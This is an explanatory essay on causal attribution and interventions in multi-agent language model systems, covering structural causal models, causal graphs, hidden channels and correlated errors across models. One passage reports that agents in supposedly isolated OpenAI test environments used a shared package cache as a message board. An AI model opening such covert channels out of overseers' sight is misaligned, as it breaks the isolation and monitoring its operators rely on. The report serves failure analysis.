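# Causal attribution and interventions in multi-agent language model systems

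## What does it mean for one agent's output to cause another's?

In a multi-agent language model system, several agents work on the same task and read one another's output. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and possibly tools, such as web search. It reads a text and produces another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) uses much the same definition and treats the conversation so far as the agent's current state. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

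Because the agents read one another's outputs, an error or a good idea in one output can carry over into the next. It may also appear there for an unrelated reason. Causal attribution distinguishes these cases, so it must define what it means for one piece of text to cause another.

### A researcher, an analyst and a writer

Suppose a town council asks three agents whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The researcher reads the question, searches the web and writes notes. The analyst reads the question and the notes and recommends either buying or waiting. The writer reads the question, the notes and the recommendation, and drafts the report for the council.

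A workflow is the arrangement that determines which agent acts when and what each one reads. An agent's context is everything it reads before it produces an output. When the workflow places one agent's output in another agent's context, that output is a message, so the researcher's notes are a message to both the analyst and the writer. A context usually holds more than messages. For a single agent taking many steps, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the full conversation history. The same list applies when there are several agents, but each has its own context, so the analyst may never see the web pages on which the researcher's notes are based.

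A trace records the messages, tool calls and results in one run, preserving the wording of each message and the order of events. The dataset behind *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks. Shah complains that existing tools show what happened, or whether the run passed, but not which step caused a failure.

In the bus example, the order of work never changes. Other systems have an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and assigns it to other agents during the run. In Martin's team, the orchestrator was a lead agent that split the proof into parts for 999 helpers. The lead and the helpers all shared notes and claimed tasks through a common database. When a system has an orchestrator, one agent's output can affect which agents run next, as well as what they read. For example, if an orchestrator read the researcher's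 notes and found them thin, it might send the researcher back to the web or skip the analyst.

### The workflow as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables in which each takes its value from its direct causes and a random input of its own. Write Q for the council's question, R for the researcher's notes, A for the analyst's recommendation and W for the writer's report. Let M be the language model, which all three agents share, and let I₁, I₂ and I₃ be their instructions. Then:

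R = f(M, I₁, Q, U₁)

A = f(M, I₂, Q, R, U₂)

W = f(M, I₃, Q, R, A, U₃)

An agent's output is a function of what the agent reads, its model and instructions, and chance. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses nearly the same form for its experiments, where an agent's output depends on the task, the history the agent is allowed to see, and its prompt.

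The U terms stand for chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a sampler draws one of them at random, so the same context can lead to different outputs. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to express a language model so that all of this chance comes from separate noise variables. With those variables fixed, each context can lead to only one output. For the researcher, U₁ also has to cover whatever the web search returns that day.

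Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign in such a model to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the left and never the reverse. They also treat each equation as a separate mechanism that someone can alter without changing the others. This makes it possible to perform an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone. To carry out do(R = r) in the bus workflow, an engineer replaces the researcher's notes with a prepared text r and lets the analyst and the writer run as usual. In the model, R = r replaces the first equation. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the idea to real systems by forcing one agent to give a manipulated output and checking whether the system's final answer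 changes.

Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that it has that value. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the runs in which X happened to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X to x in every run. A controlled experiment that randomises X normally measures the second quantity (Pearl, 2009, *Causal inference in statistics*).

The two can differ greatly, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose many towns use the bus workflow. Half are flat and half are hilly, and each town describes its terrain in the question, which every agent reads.

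| | Flat towns | Hilly towns |
|---|---|---|
| Notes favour electric buses | 90% | 10% |
| Analyst recommends buying, after favourable notes | 90% | 30% |
| Analyst recommends buying, after unfavourable notes | 70% | 10% |

Someone who only has the traces will find that the analyst recommends buying after 84% of favourable notes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) and after 16% of unfavourable ones (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1). The gap is 68 percentage points. Now let an engineer paste favourable notes into the analyst's context for every town, and then unfavourable notes for every town. The analyst recommends buying in 60% of runs under the first condition and 40% under the second. In symbols:

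P(A = buy | R = favourable) = 0.84

P(A = buy | do(R = favourable)) = 0.60

The notes affect the analyst by 20 points in either kind of town. The other 48 points come from the terrain, which shifts the notes and the recommendation in the same direction. Terrain is a confounder, a common cause that makes two outputs vary together whether or not one affects the other. The model M would also be a confounder if different towns ran the workflow on different models.

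Pearl shows that no definition in terms of correlations alone picks out the confounders, so searching the records for anything that correlates with both outputs will not identify them. The analyst's recommendation correlates with the notes and with the writer's report, much as the terrain does. But the notes affect the report partly through the recommendation, so an engineer who "corrected" for it would remove part of the effect in question. Distinguishing a confounder from an intermediate step takes prior knowledge of what depends on what. Builders of agent workflows have more of this knowledge than most epidemiologists do, because they decide which agent reads what.

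### Average effects, single cases and responsibility

The 20 points measure how much the researcher's notes affect the analyst's recommendations on average, across many runs. But suppose a council receives a bad report: the notes for its town gave a battery price that was far too low, and the analyst recommended buying. The council wants to know whether the analyst would have recommended waiting if the price had been right. This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in this particular run had one thing been different. Halpern and Pearl make a similar distinction between asking prospectively whether one variable could change another and asking retrospectively whether one event was the actual cause of another.

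Correcting the price and running the analyst again does not quite answer the council's question, because the second run also uses new random draws. If the analyst reads the corrected notes and recommends waiting, either the correction or the new draws may be responsible. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a single model. A user asks for the model's favourite colour, and it answers blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues from there, it thanks the user for asking. But it also thanks the user when "blue" is left in place and the model continues again, so the new ending came from new random draws. The paper's method stores the state of the random number generator at each token and reuses it after the change. In the illustration, the model's continuation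 then describes purple as the colour of lavender.

More reruns do not fully solve the problem. Suppose the analyst recommends buying in 90 of 100 runs for flat towns with favourable notes, and would do so in 70 with unfavourable notes. At least 20 of the 90 recommendations then depended on the notes. The number could be as high as 30, because unfavourable notes lead to "wait" in 30 runs, and favourable notes might have led to "buy" in all 30. Repeating the experiment makes the 90 and the 70 more precise but does not narrow the range from 20 to 30. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two structural models can agree about the result of every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the sampler works. For most practical purposes, the range may be good enough. In this example, between 22% and 33% of the recommendations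 to buy would have changed with unfavourable notes, so any particular one probably would not have.

Whether an agent is responsible for an outcome is a separate question from whether it caused it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but it may be wrong to blame the doctor if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. What counts may be what he should have known. Their formal definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which they think a moral judgement needs.

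In the bus workflow, too, causing a failure is different from being at fault for it. Suppose the low battery price came from an out-of-date web page, the researcher copied it into its notes, and without it the analyst would have recommended waiting. The notes then caused the bad recommendation. Whether anyone is at fault depends on facts that rerunning the workflow can't establish, such as whether the engineer who built it knew that the search tool returned old pages, or whether the council had promised to have a person check the figures. Failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step that caused a failed run, is a claim about causes in a single case. It can show an engineer where to make a repair without settling who is responsible for the damage.

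### Why reading and matching fall short

A trace can prove that the analyst read the notes, which shows only that the notes could have influenced its output. Text can be in an agent's context without affecting what the agent writes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has a category for agents that ignore another agent's input.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a single agent's use of its own reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the logic of an agent's first reasoning step and then let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of cases on scientific questions and 20% on mathematical ones. These percentages deserve some caution because the agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the paper gives the size of the study as both 500 queries and 30 audited traces. But the difference between subjects makes sense, since a model has little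 need of the text in front of it to recall a fact it learned in training, whereas a calculation has to build on earlier steps. An analyst agent whose training already favors electric buses could make similarly little use of the researcher's notes.

The presence of a message can also have an effect that is independent of its content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this with pairs of agents that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. They compared the receiver's accuracy on school mathematics problems when it got no message, the right message, or a message the sender had produced for a different problem. With one small model, the message for a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message. The content of the right message offset 5.17 of those points, so two sizeable effects nearly cancelled out,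 leaving a net drop of only 1 point. Both effects reversed sign with a larger model, so these figures may not hold for other systems. The distinction between a message's presence and its content also applies to text messages.

The analyst's answer may match the researcher's earlier notes without being caused by them, because both agents may have drawn the same conclusion from the same question. The timing rules out only an effect of the analyst's answer on notes that the researcher had already finished. Agents often agree without influencing each other, so *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares agents that communicate with the same agents working separately. A message can also change an answer by provoking disagreement. For example, notes that read like a sales brochure might make the analyst wary and push its answer towards waiting.

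Matching answers are weak evidence that one agent's output caused another's. In an example from *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), four agents work on a problem about painting rooms. Two of them read only the question. One multiplies the 7 remaining rooms by 7 and returns 49; the other subtracts 35 from 84 and also returns 49. A third agent, a programming expert, reads the question and the second agent's working, writes a program and returns 49 as well. The programming expert might well have reached 49 without the second agent's message, since the first two agents did so from the question alone. Testing whether the message caused its answer would require putting a wrong number in the message, such as 42, and running the programming expert again, preferably many times.

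## How can the dependencies between agents be drawn as a graph?

The three equations for the bus workflow can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Papers on multi-agent systems contain many similar-looking graphs, but their arrows often represent something other than direct causation.

### Three graphs of one workflow

A communication graph shows which agents may write to which others. In *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an arrow from one agent to another means the second can read the first one's output. *MOC* (2026) records the same information as a grid of ones and zeros, with a one for each link. An engineer can draw this graph before the system runs.

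A trace graph shows what each agent had in its context during one run. It can lack arrows that the communication graph has, for example if the researcher's notes were too long and the software cut them off before they reached the writer.

A causal graph has an arrow from X to Y if changing X, while holding every other variable in the graph fixed, would change the probabilities of Y in at least some circumstances.

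Suppose that the writer in the bus workflow receives the notes but bases its report entirely on the recommendation. Suppose also that the researcher saves a table of battery prices in a folder, and that the analyst's spreadsheet tool loads whatever is in that folder. The engineer has forgotten about the folder, and the trace does not record who put the file there. The three graphs then differ:

| Link | Communication graph | Trace graph | Causal graph |
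|---|---|---|---|
| Notes → recommendation | yes | yes | yes |
| Recommendation → report | yes | yes | yes |
| Notes → report | yes | yes | no |
| Price table → recommendation | no | no | yes |

The notes can still affect the report by changing the recommendation, so the causal graph lacks only the direct arrow between them. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph left out the recommendation, an arrow from the notes to the report would be correct.

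### Hidden channels and missing arrows

The price folder is a hidden channel, which is a route between agents that is missing from the graph. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) built one on purpose in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store where it could save values under names of its choice. The instructions described the store as the agent's own scratch space and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it.

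Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation. One agent had to work out C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report C_A times C_B. Only another agent had the number needed to compute C_A. In one run, the two agents saved their halves (34 and 39) to the shared store and checked it again. Each found a name it had not written, read the value and submitted the correct answer, 1326. The store did not mark who had written what, so each agent's record shows only that it read a number. To find the link between the agents, someone has to match the reads to the writes.

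The researchers then made the store private without changing how it looked to the agents. In two independently built versions of the experiment, the number of runs in which both agents answered correctly fell to 0 out of 50, from 49 in one version and 47 in the other. Because only the sharing had changed, this is good evidence of a causal link.

The same run also contains a read that had no effect on the answer. The other two agents had self-contained tasks, and both happened to save their results under the name "eighth_term". The second agent's 77 overwrote the first agent's 52. When the first agent read the entry back, it noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52. A trace graph would have an arrow from the second agent to the first. A causal graph would have that arrow if the first agent's node stands for its reasoning, which mentions the error, but not if the node stands for its answer,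 which the 77 did not change.

Hidden channels also occur by accident. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another noticed each other's traces in a shared software package cache and used the cache as a message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR that counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board.

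Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a much stronger assumption than including one. An arrow from the notes to the recommendation allows for a large or tiny effect, while a missing arrow rules out any direct effect, whatever the notes contain. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for an arrow that holds all the other possible causes fixed, changes one, and compares the resulting outputs over many trials. A difference under a single setting is enough to establish the arrow. The test can't establish that there is no arrow, because the outputs would have to match under every setting and the number of possible notes is unlimited.

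In practice, we have to use knowledge of how the system works to decide which arrows to leave out. An analyst agent cannot depend on a report that does not exist yet, or on a file it cannot open. Timing is a safe reason to omit an arrow, but lack of access is only as reliable as the isolation between the agents, which failed in OpenAI's case.

### Feedback and shared histories

Suppose the writer sends its draft back to the analyst, who revises the recommendation, after which the writer revises the report. With one node per agent, the graph has an arrow from the analyst to the writer and another back again, and the equations no longer give an order in which to compute the two outputs. The usual solution is to unroll the graph over time, with a separate node for each turn:

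A₁ → W₁ → A₂ → W₂

If the agents can see their own earlier work, the graph also has arrows from A₁ to A₂ and from W₁ to W₂. If the writer can still see the first recommendation, there is another from A₁ to W₂. An agent can only read text that already exists, so every arrow points forward in time and the unrolled graph has no cycle. For systems with feedback, Orujlu and colleagues mention the alternative of solving for an equilibrium in which all the variables are consistent with one another. That seems a poor fit for agents that take turns, since a conversation may end long before it reaches an equilibrium. Unrolling the graph does mean that the analyst's effect on the writer is no longer a single quantity, because the first recommendation may strongly affect the final report while the second has almost no effect.

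Timing can determine which arrows exist in the graph. In the "eighth_term" run, the two agents wrote their values five seconds apart. If they had written in the opposite order, the other agent would have found a number under its own label that it had not written.

Many systems let every agent read the whole conversation, so each message is a possible cause of every later one. A run of n messages then has n(n − 1)/2 possible arrows, which is 45 for 10 messages and 4,950 for 100. Zhao (2026) points out in *GRADE* that such a graph contains no information beyond the length of the run. Zhao drew graphs this way for 126 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of multi-agent failures, and the number of steps determined the number of arrows in every one.

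The assumption is still a safe starting point for an experiment. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for a single agent taking many steps. Each step may depend on all earlier ones, so changing step 3 of 10 means rerunning steps 4 to 10. An unnecessary arrow adds some computing time, but wrongly omitting one is worse, because the rerun then keeps an old output that should have changed. The same reasoning applies to several agents that share a history. If each agent instead has a private context, only the agents downstream of the change need to run again, provided there are no hidden channels.

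### What should a node stand for?

The examples so far mostly use one node per message. This suits a workflow in which each agent sends only one message, but it doesn't show what in a message mattered. If an engineer replaces the researcher's notes and the recommendation changes, the cause might be the battery price in the notes, their tone or their length.

Each node in the graph could be a single token, the level at which a language model computes. Each token depends on all the tokens before it in the context, so the graph would be enormous and contain nearly every possible arrow. Useful questions are also hard to ask at this level, because a fact like "the notes underestimated the price" is about a passage rather than any single token.

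A common compromise is to make each step, such as one tool call or decision, a node. This separates the researcher's web search from the notes that followed, so an engineer can see whether the bad price came from the search or from a copying error. Zhao's graphs also have nodes for files and database rows, so a shared folder appears in the graph. A graph of steps still doesn't show influences within a step, for example how an agent's private reasoning affects its final wording.

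A graph with one node per agent is small and easy to read, but it merges everything an agent did during the run. An analyst agent that gave good advice in turn 2 and bad advice in turn 9 becomes one node with one arrow to the writer agent. Feedback between agents creates cycles in the graph, and "changing the analyst" could mean anything from correcting one sentence to swapping its model.

### Two methods that build graphs from logs

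Traces are easy to collect, so several research groups have tried to build causal graphs from them automatically. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds its graph with fixed rules. Each logged action becomes a node. An arrow joins two actions if the same agent performed them one after the other, if one sent a message that the other received, or if one produced a variable that the other used. The program starts at the step where the error appears and follows the arrows backwards, up to ten arrows away, to collect candidate causes. It then ranks the candidates by a weighted score, in which a group of features called "position" counts for 70% and the pattern of connections for 20%.

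Wang tested the method on 550 synthetic failures, each with 8 to 15 actions and a bug inserted at a known step. It ranked the right step first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the log and 9.1% for random guessing. But it reached 87.3% with the position features alone, and only 34.5% with the connection features alone.

When the score averages the position features, a step's place counted from the start cancels out its place counted from the end, leaving only the step's distance from the error and its depth, both measured in the graph. Since 61% of the arrows join an agent's consecutive actions, these measures probably reflect the order of events more than the flow of information. They predict the bug so well, which suggests that the synthetic failures follow a regular pattern. Wang argues that early mistakes do disproportionate damage in real systems too. This may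 be true, but the benchmark can't provide evidence for it, because its design put 60% of the bugs at steps 2 and 3.

The inserted bugs can be called causes because Wang checked that removing each one prevented the error. The arrows have not been tested in a comparable way. The graph would have an arrow from the code to the approval even if the reviewer would have approved anything the programmer wrote. This trace graph is useful for narrowing a search, but it omits dependencies that the trace doesn't record. If a shared folder were the only link between two agents, the backward search would never reach the agent that saved the file.

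Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, have a language model draw the graph instead. Their method, CHIEF, works in stages:

1. The model divides the log into subtasks, using worked examples from other problems as a guide, and summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and produced.
2. It draws arrows between consecutive subtasks, between agents within a subtask, and between steps where data passed from one to the other. The first two kinds come with notes on how a mistake upstream would show up downstream.
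3. It writes a checklist for each subtask and works backwards through the graph, looking for subtasks, agents and steps that fall short.
4. It picks one culprit from these candidates by asking, among other things, whether an error came from upstream and whether a later step corrected it.

The authors call the last stage "counterfactual attribution", but it consists of a prompt. Nobody corrects the suspected step and runs the system again.

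CHIEF was tested on the 184 failed runs in Who&When, where human experts had agreed on the responsible agent and step. Of these, 126 came from automatically designed systems and are mostly short, while the other 58 came from a hand-built system and are longer. When its prompts included the correct answer to the task, CHIEF named the right agent in about 77% of runs in both groups. It named the right step in 52% of runs from the automatically designed systems and 29% of those from the hand-built one. Without the correct answer, its accuracy on runs from the automatically designed systems dropped to 69% for agents and 46% for steps.

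The graph itself helped find the right step but not the right agent. On the 58 hand-built runs, a model that read the plain log found the right step in 3 and the right agent in 29. With the graph but without the later stages, those counts were 11 and 22. The full method found the right step in 17 runs. A competing method that repeatedly reran the systems and compared the results found it in 24, but used about eight times as many tokens.

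These scores measure agreement with human readers about which step was to blame. They do not test the arrows, and a model that already knows the correct answer may well draw arrows to fit a neat explanation of the failure. Wang and colleagues warn that hallucinated arrows could distort the diagnosis. Showing that an arrow is causal would require a test like the one in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which blocks one message at a time and reruns the system.

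Other log-based methods are described more cautiously. *DCFA* (2026) calls its graph "causal-inspired" and its arrows "putative". *ASCon* (2026) describes its arrows as dependencies, and has a model draw one whenever a step reuses an earlier step's content, responds to it, or works within a goal or context that the earlier step set. The last criterion is so broad that, in the bus workflow, it would connect the council's question to every later step.

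Zhao proposes labelling each arrow by the evidence for it. An arrow is "observed" if the trace shows two steps touching the same resource, "declared" if extra logging recorded the access, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption, such as every step using the whole history. Zhao notes that even an observed arrow shows only shared access, which does not prove that one step relied on the other.

Zhao also tested whether the arrows carry information, using six collections of runs in which mostly single agents used tools, wrote code or browsed the web. In three of the six, features of the graphs improved predictions of failure over a simple model based on the size of the run. Zhao then rewired the graphs, keeping the number of arrows into each step but changing which earlier steps they came from. After correction for multiple tests, the real graphs did not predict failure detectably better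 than the rewired ones in any collection. A graph can therefore help to predict failures without its particular arrows being right, so predictive success is weak evidence for them. The result does not prove that the arrows were wrong, partly because two of the four features could not change under the rewiring.

### Messages as part of the arrows

Treating the researcher's notes as a single node hides the fact that two agents read them. The intervention do(R = r) replaces the notes for both the analyst and the writer. An engineer could also replace them in the analyst's context alone, and a graph with one node for the notes has no place for that change. Orujlu and colleagues make room for it by giving every arrow its own message. In slightly simplified notation, the message from j to i and the value of i are:

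Mᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ × Hᵢⱼ(Vⱼ)

Vᵢ = Fᵢ(all messages to i, Uᵢ)

Here Vⱼ is the sender's output, and Hᵢⱼ is the version the channel delivers, for example the notes trimmed to one page. Aⱼᵢ is 1 if the link exists in this run and 0 otherwise. Fᵢ is how the receiver combines its messages, and Uᵢ is chance. An intervention on an arrow replaces one Hᵢⱼ and leaves the sender and its other receivers alone.

Such interventions can reveal differences that interventions on nodes cannot. Suppose one system computes x(y + z) and another computes xy + xz, and only the inputs and the final result are accessible. The systems return the same result for every choice of x, y and z, so setting the inputs cannot distinguish them. Let x = 2 and y = z = 1, and replace x by 3 on only one of the arrows leading out of it. The first system returns 6 because it uses x only once, while the second returns 5 because it uses x twice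 and one of those uses still receives 2.

The A terms also let the graph itself vary. In most structural causal models the arrows are fixed, but here background variables can determine which arrows exist and how each receiver behaves. In a system of agents, an orchestrator's plan could be such a variable, and so could an ordinary instruction. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 to 1 out of 50.

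If nobody can see which links were active, even perfect experiments on the nodes may be ambiguous. Orujlu and colleagues prove this with a numerical example, which fits the bus workflow well. Suppose the software sometimes fails to deliver the notes, and that without them the analyst recommends buying half the time. Consider two possible systems:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes reach the analyst | 50% | 80% |
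| Buys after receiving favourable notes | 80% | 68.75% |
| Buys after receiving unfavourable notes | 20% | 31.25% |
| Buys overall if an engineer makes the notes favourable | 65% | 65% |
| Buys overall if an engineer makes the notes unfavourable | 35% | 35% |

The first system has an unreliable link and an analyst who takes the notes seriously, while the second has a more reliable link and a more sceptical analyst. Setting the notes gives identical results in both systems. But if the engineer alters the link so that the analyst obeys any notes that arrive, favourable notes lead the first system to recommend buying in 75% of runs and the second in 90%. For language agents, an easier remedy is to log every agent's full context, so that missing deliveries are visible.

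A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the available experiments would determine it. Orujlu and colleagues show that, under fairly demanding conditions, experiments can identify how the background variables produce links and how each node responds to its direct causes. The experimenter must be able to measure the background variables and the outputs, recover the links by repeated probing, and set any combination of background variables and outputs. Each possible link must also be present in some runs and absent in others.

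To identify the message on a single arrow, the experimenter has to substitute a range of messages on that arrow while holding the receiver's other inputs fixed, and different messages must produce detectably different behaviour. The substitute that reproduces the receiver's normal behaviour then shows what the arrow normally carries. With text agents, the trace usually contains the message already, so there is less to discover. The method could also fail to distinguish two wordings of the same battery price, because the analyst would probably respond to both in the same way.

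Orujlu and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations of a human retina and of gene regulation. In the retina, they blocked 40% of the connections between two cell types and strengthened the rest to compensate. When they fixed the voltage of a single light-sensitive cell, the altered retina behaved much like the original. When they instead changed the strength of the connections, the average difference between the two retinas was about three times as large. They ran only two random versions of the retina, but the gene simulation showed the same pattern with a much larger gap. Neither simulation involved language models, whose messages are far harder to vary systematically than a voltage.

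## Why do agents agree when neither has influenced the other?

Two agents can give matching answers in run after run with no arrow between them in the causal graph, because something else has arrows into both. In the bus example, the terrain shifted both the notes and the recommendation. Most multi-agent systems have several common causes like this. The agents usually work on the same question, often run on the same model, and may share instructions, documents and an orchestrator.

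### Easy and hard questions

Suppose two agents, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions without communicating. Half the questions are easy, and each agent gets an easy question right with probability 0.9. The other half are hard, and the probability drops to 0.3. On any one question, whether A succeeds has no bearing on whether B does. The expected counts are:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
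| Both right | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Only A right | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Only B right | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 245 | 250 |

A is right on 600 questions, and B is right on 450 of those. A is wrong on 400, and B is right on 150 of those. So:

P(B right | A right) = 450/600 = 0.75

P(B right | A wrong) = 150/400 = 0.375

In the records, B is twice as likely to be right when A is right. Now let an engineer replace A's answer with the correct one on every question. B never sees A's answer, so B still succeeds on 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half:

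P(B right | do(A right)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Forcing A to be wrong also leaves B's accuracy at 0.6. The gap in the records exists because A's result is evidence of whether a question is easy or hard. Of the questions A got right, 75% are easy, compared with 12.5% of those it got wrong. The gap disappears when easy and hard questions are analyzed separately. On easy questions, B is right 90% of the time whether A was right (405 of 450) or wrong (45 of 50). On hard questions, B is right 30% of the time in both cases (45 of 150 and 105 of 350).

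In practice, engineers have to estimate which questions are easy. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) estimates a question's difficulty from the share of models, excluding the one under study, that answer it correctly. With four models, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Sorting questions into such rough groups can leave much of the gap in place. If one in five difficulty labels in the example were wrong, B would be right on 85% of the "easy" questions that A got right and on 52% of those that A got wrong. A gap that remains after sorting by estimated difficulty is therefore poor evidence of influence.

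Raw counts of shared failures can also make runs look more dependent than they are. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), five model runs with web search all failed on the same 244 of 423 questions. Five independent runs would share about as many failures if each failed on 90% of the questions.

### Errors on one question and across many

Two studies separate the relation between agents' errors on a single question from the relation across a whole set of questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a large city. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models, before any communication between agents, so debate cannot explain the results. Each team consisted of 2 to 30 copies of one model.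 They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's overall bias, cⱼ is its additional average error on question j, and uⱼₖ is the remaining error in answer k.

On a given question, the remainders of two teammates were almost uncorrelated, at between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. Across questions, however, the average errors of two different models correlated at 0.827. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate this number, and calculations less sensitive to such extremes give 0.64 to 0.67. The models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but removing that trend still left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

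As a result, large teams were hardly better than single agents. A team of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas answers that were unbiased and independent on each question would have reduced it by 74–79%. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning turned off, so the exact numbers may not hold for stronger models.

Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, found a similar contrast with a yes-or-no task. They had eight language model classifiers judge whether a chatbot's response was unsafe, calling each one 100 times on each of 20 prompts. The answers of two classifiers had correlations between −0.10 and 0.15 within a prompt, but up to 0.69 across prompts. One of the 20 prompts failed a test of independence at the 5% level, which is the number expected by chance.

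The low correlations within a question fit the structural causal model, in which every agent has its own random input. A strong correlation would suggest a hidden channel between agents, or random inputs that are not really separate. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, created shared random inputs by giving every question in a pass over a benchmark the same random seed, the number from which software computes its "random" draws. The model then tended to get groups of questions right or wrong together. Ali did not detect this pattern in any of twelve runs with separate seeds. Two agents that start from the same seed could give correlated answers for the same reason.

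A correlation across questions does not show which common cause produced it. Fortuna and Bertalanič warn that the correlation they found could come from knowledge the models picked up from similar text, from properties of the questions, or from mistakes in the answer key. They could largely rule out only mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by about 5%.

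When forecasters' errors correlate, the common cause can be the outcome, because each error is the difference between a forecast and that outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Shared outcomes affect human errors too, so the difference suggests that the models have more in common than people do, but it doesn't identify what they share.

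### Shared models and training data

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for dependence in the wrong answers of over 350 models. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right, so the researchers measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

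| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Being from the same company was associated with 7 points more agreement between models on HuggingFace and 2 points more on Helm. Sharing a base architecture was associated with another 8 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard with that information. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for these factors. Two models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Agents that use models from different vendors may therefore not be independent.

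However, random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are far more tempting than others and two readers with nothing else in common could both choose them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) compared 72 models and found that much of their apparent excess agreement disappeared or reversed once the baseline accounted for question difficulty.

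Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated from the other 36 how often wrong answers to a question would coincide. They then measured how well the two models' responses to 100 unrelated prompts compressed together, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Pairs that wrote more similarly shared more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.216 between difference in writing and shared error. It suggests that pairs of models have something in common beyond the questions, which could be training data, training methods or something else.

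Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, separated the part specific to a model from the part due to difficulty. Their models read the opening rounds of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and inferred which of two conventions each player used for giving and reading hints. Three observers, usually copies of one model, judged every player separately. The researchers then compared how often all three were wrong with two predictions, one assuming independent errors and the other allowing for the difficulty of each player and the accuracy of the model:

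| Observers | Accuracy | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, given difficulty | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini copies | 63% | 5.0% | about 19% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 copies | 79% | 1.0% | about 10% | 13.9% |
| Opus 5.5 copies | 79% | 0.9% | about 10% | 16.2% |
| Different Claude models | 75% | 1.7% | about 12% | 12.2% |

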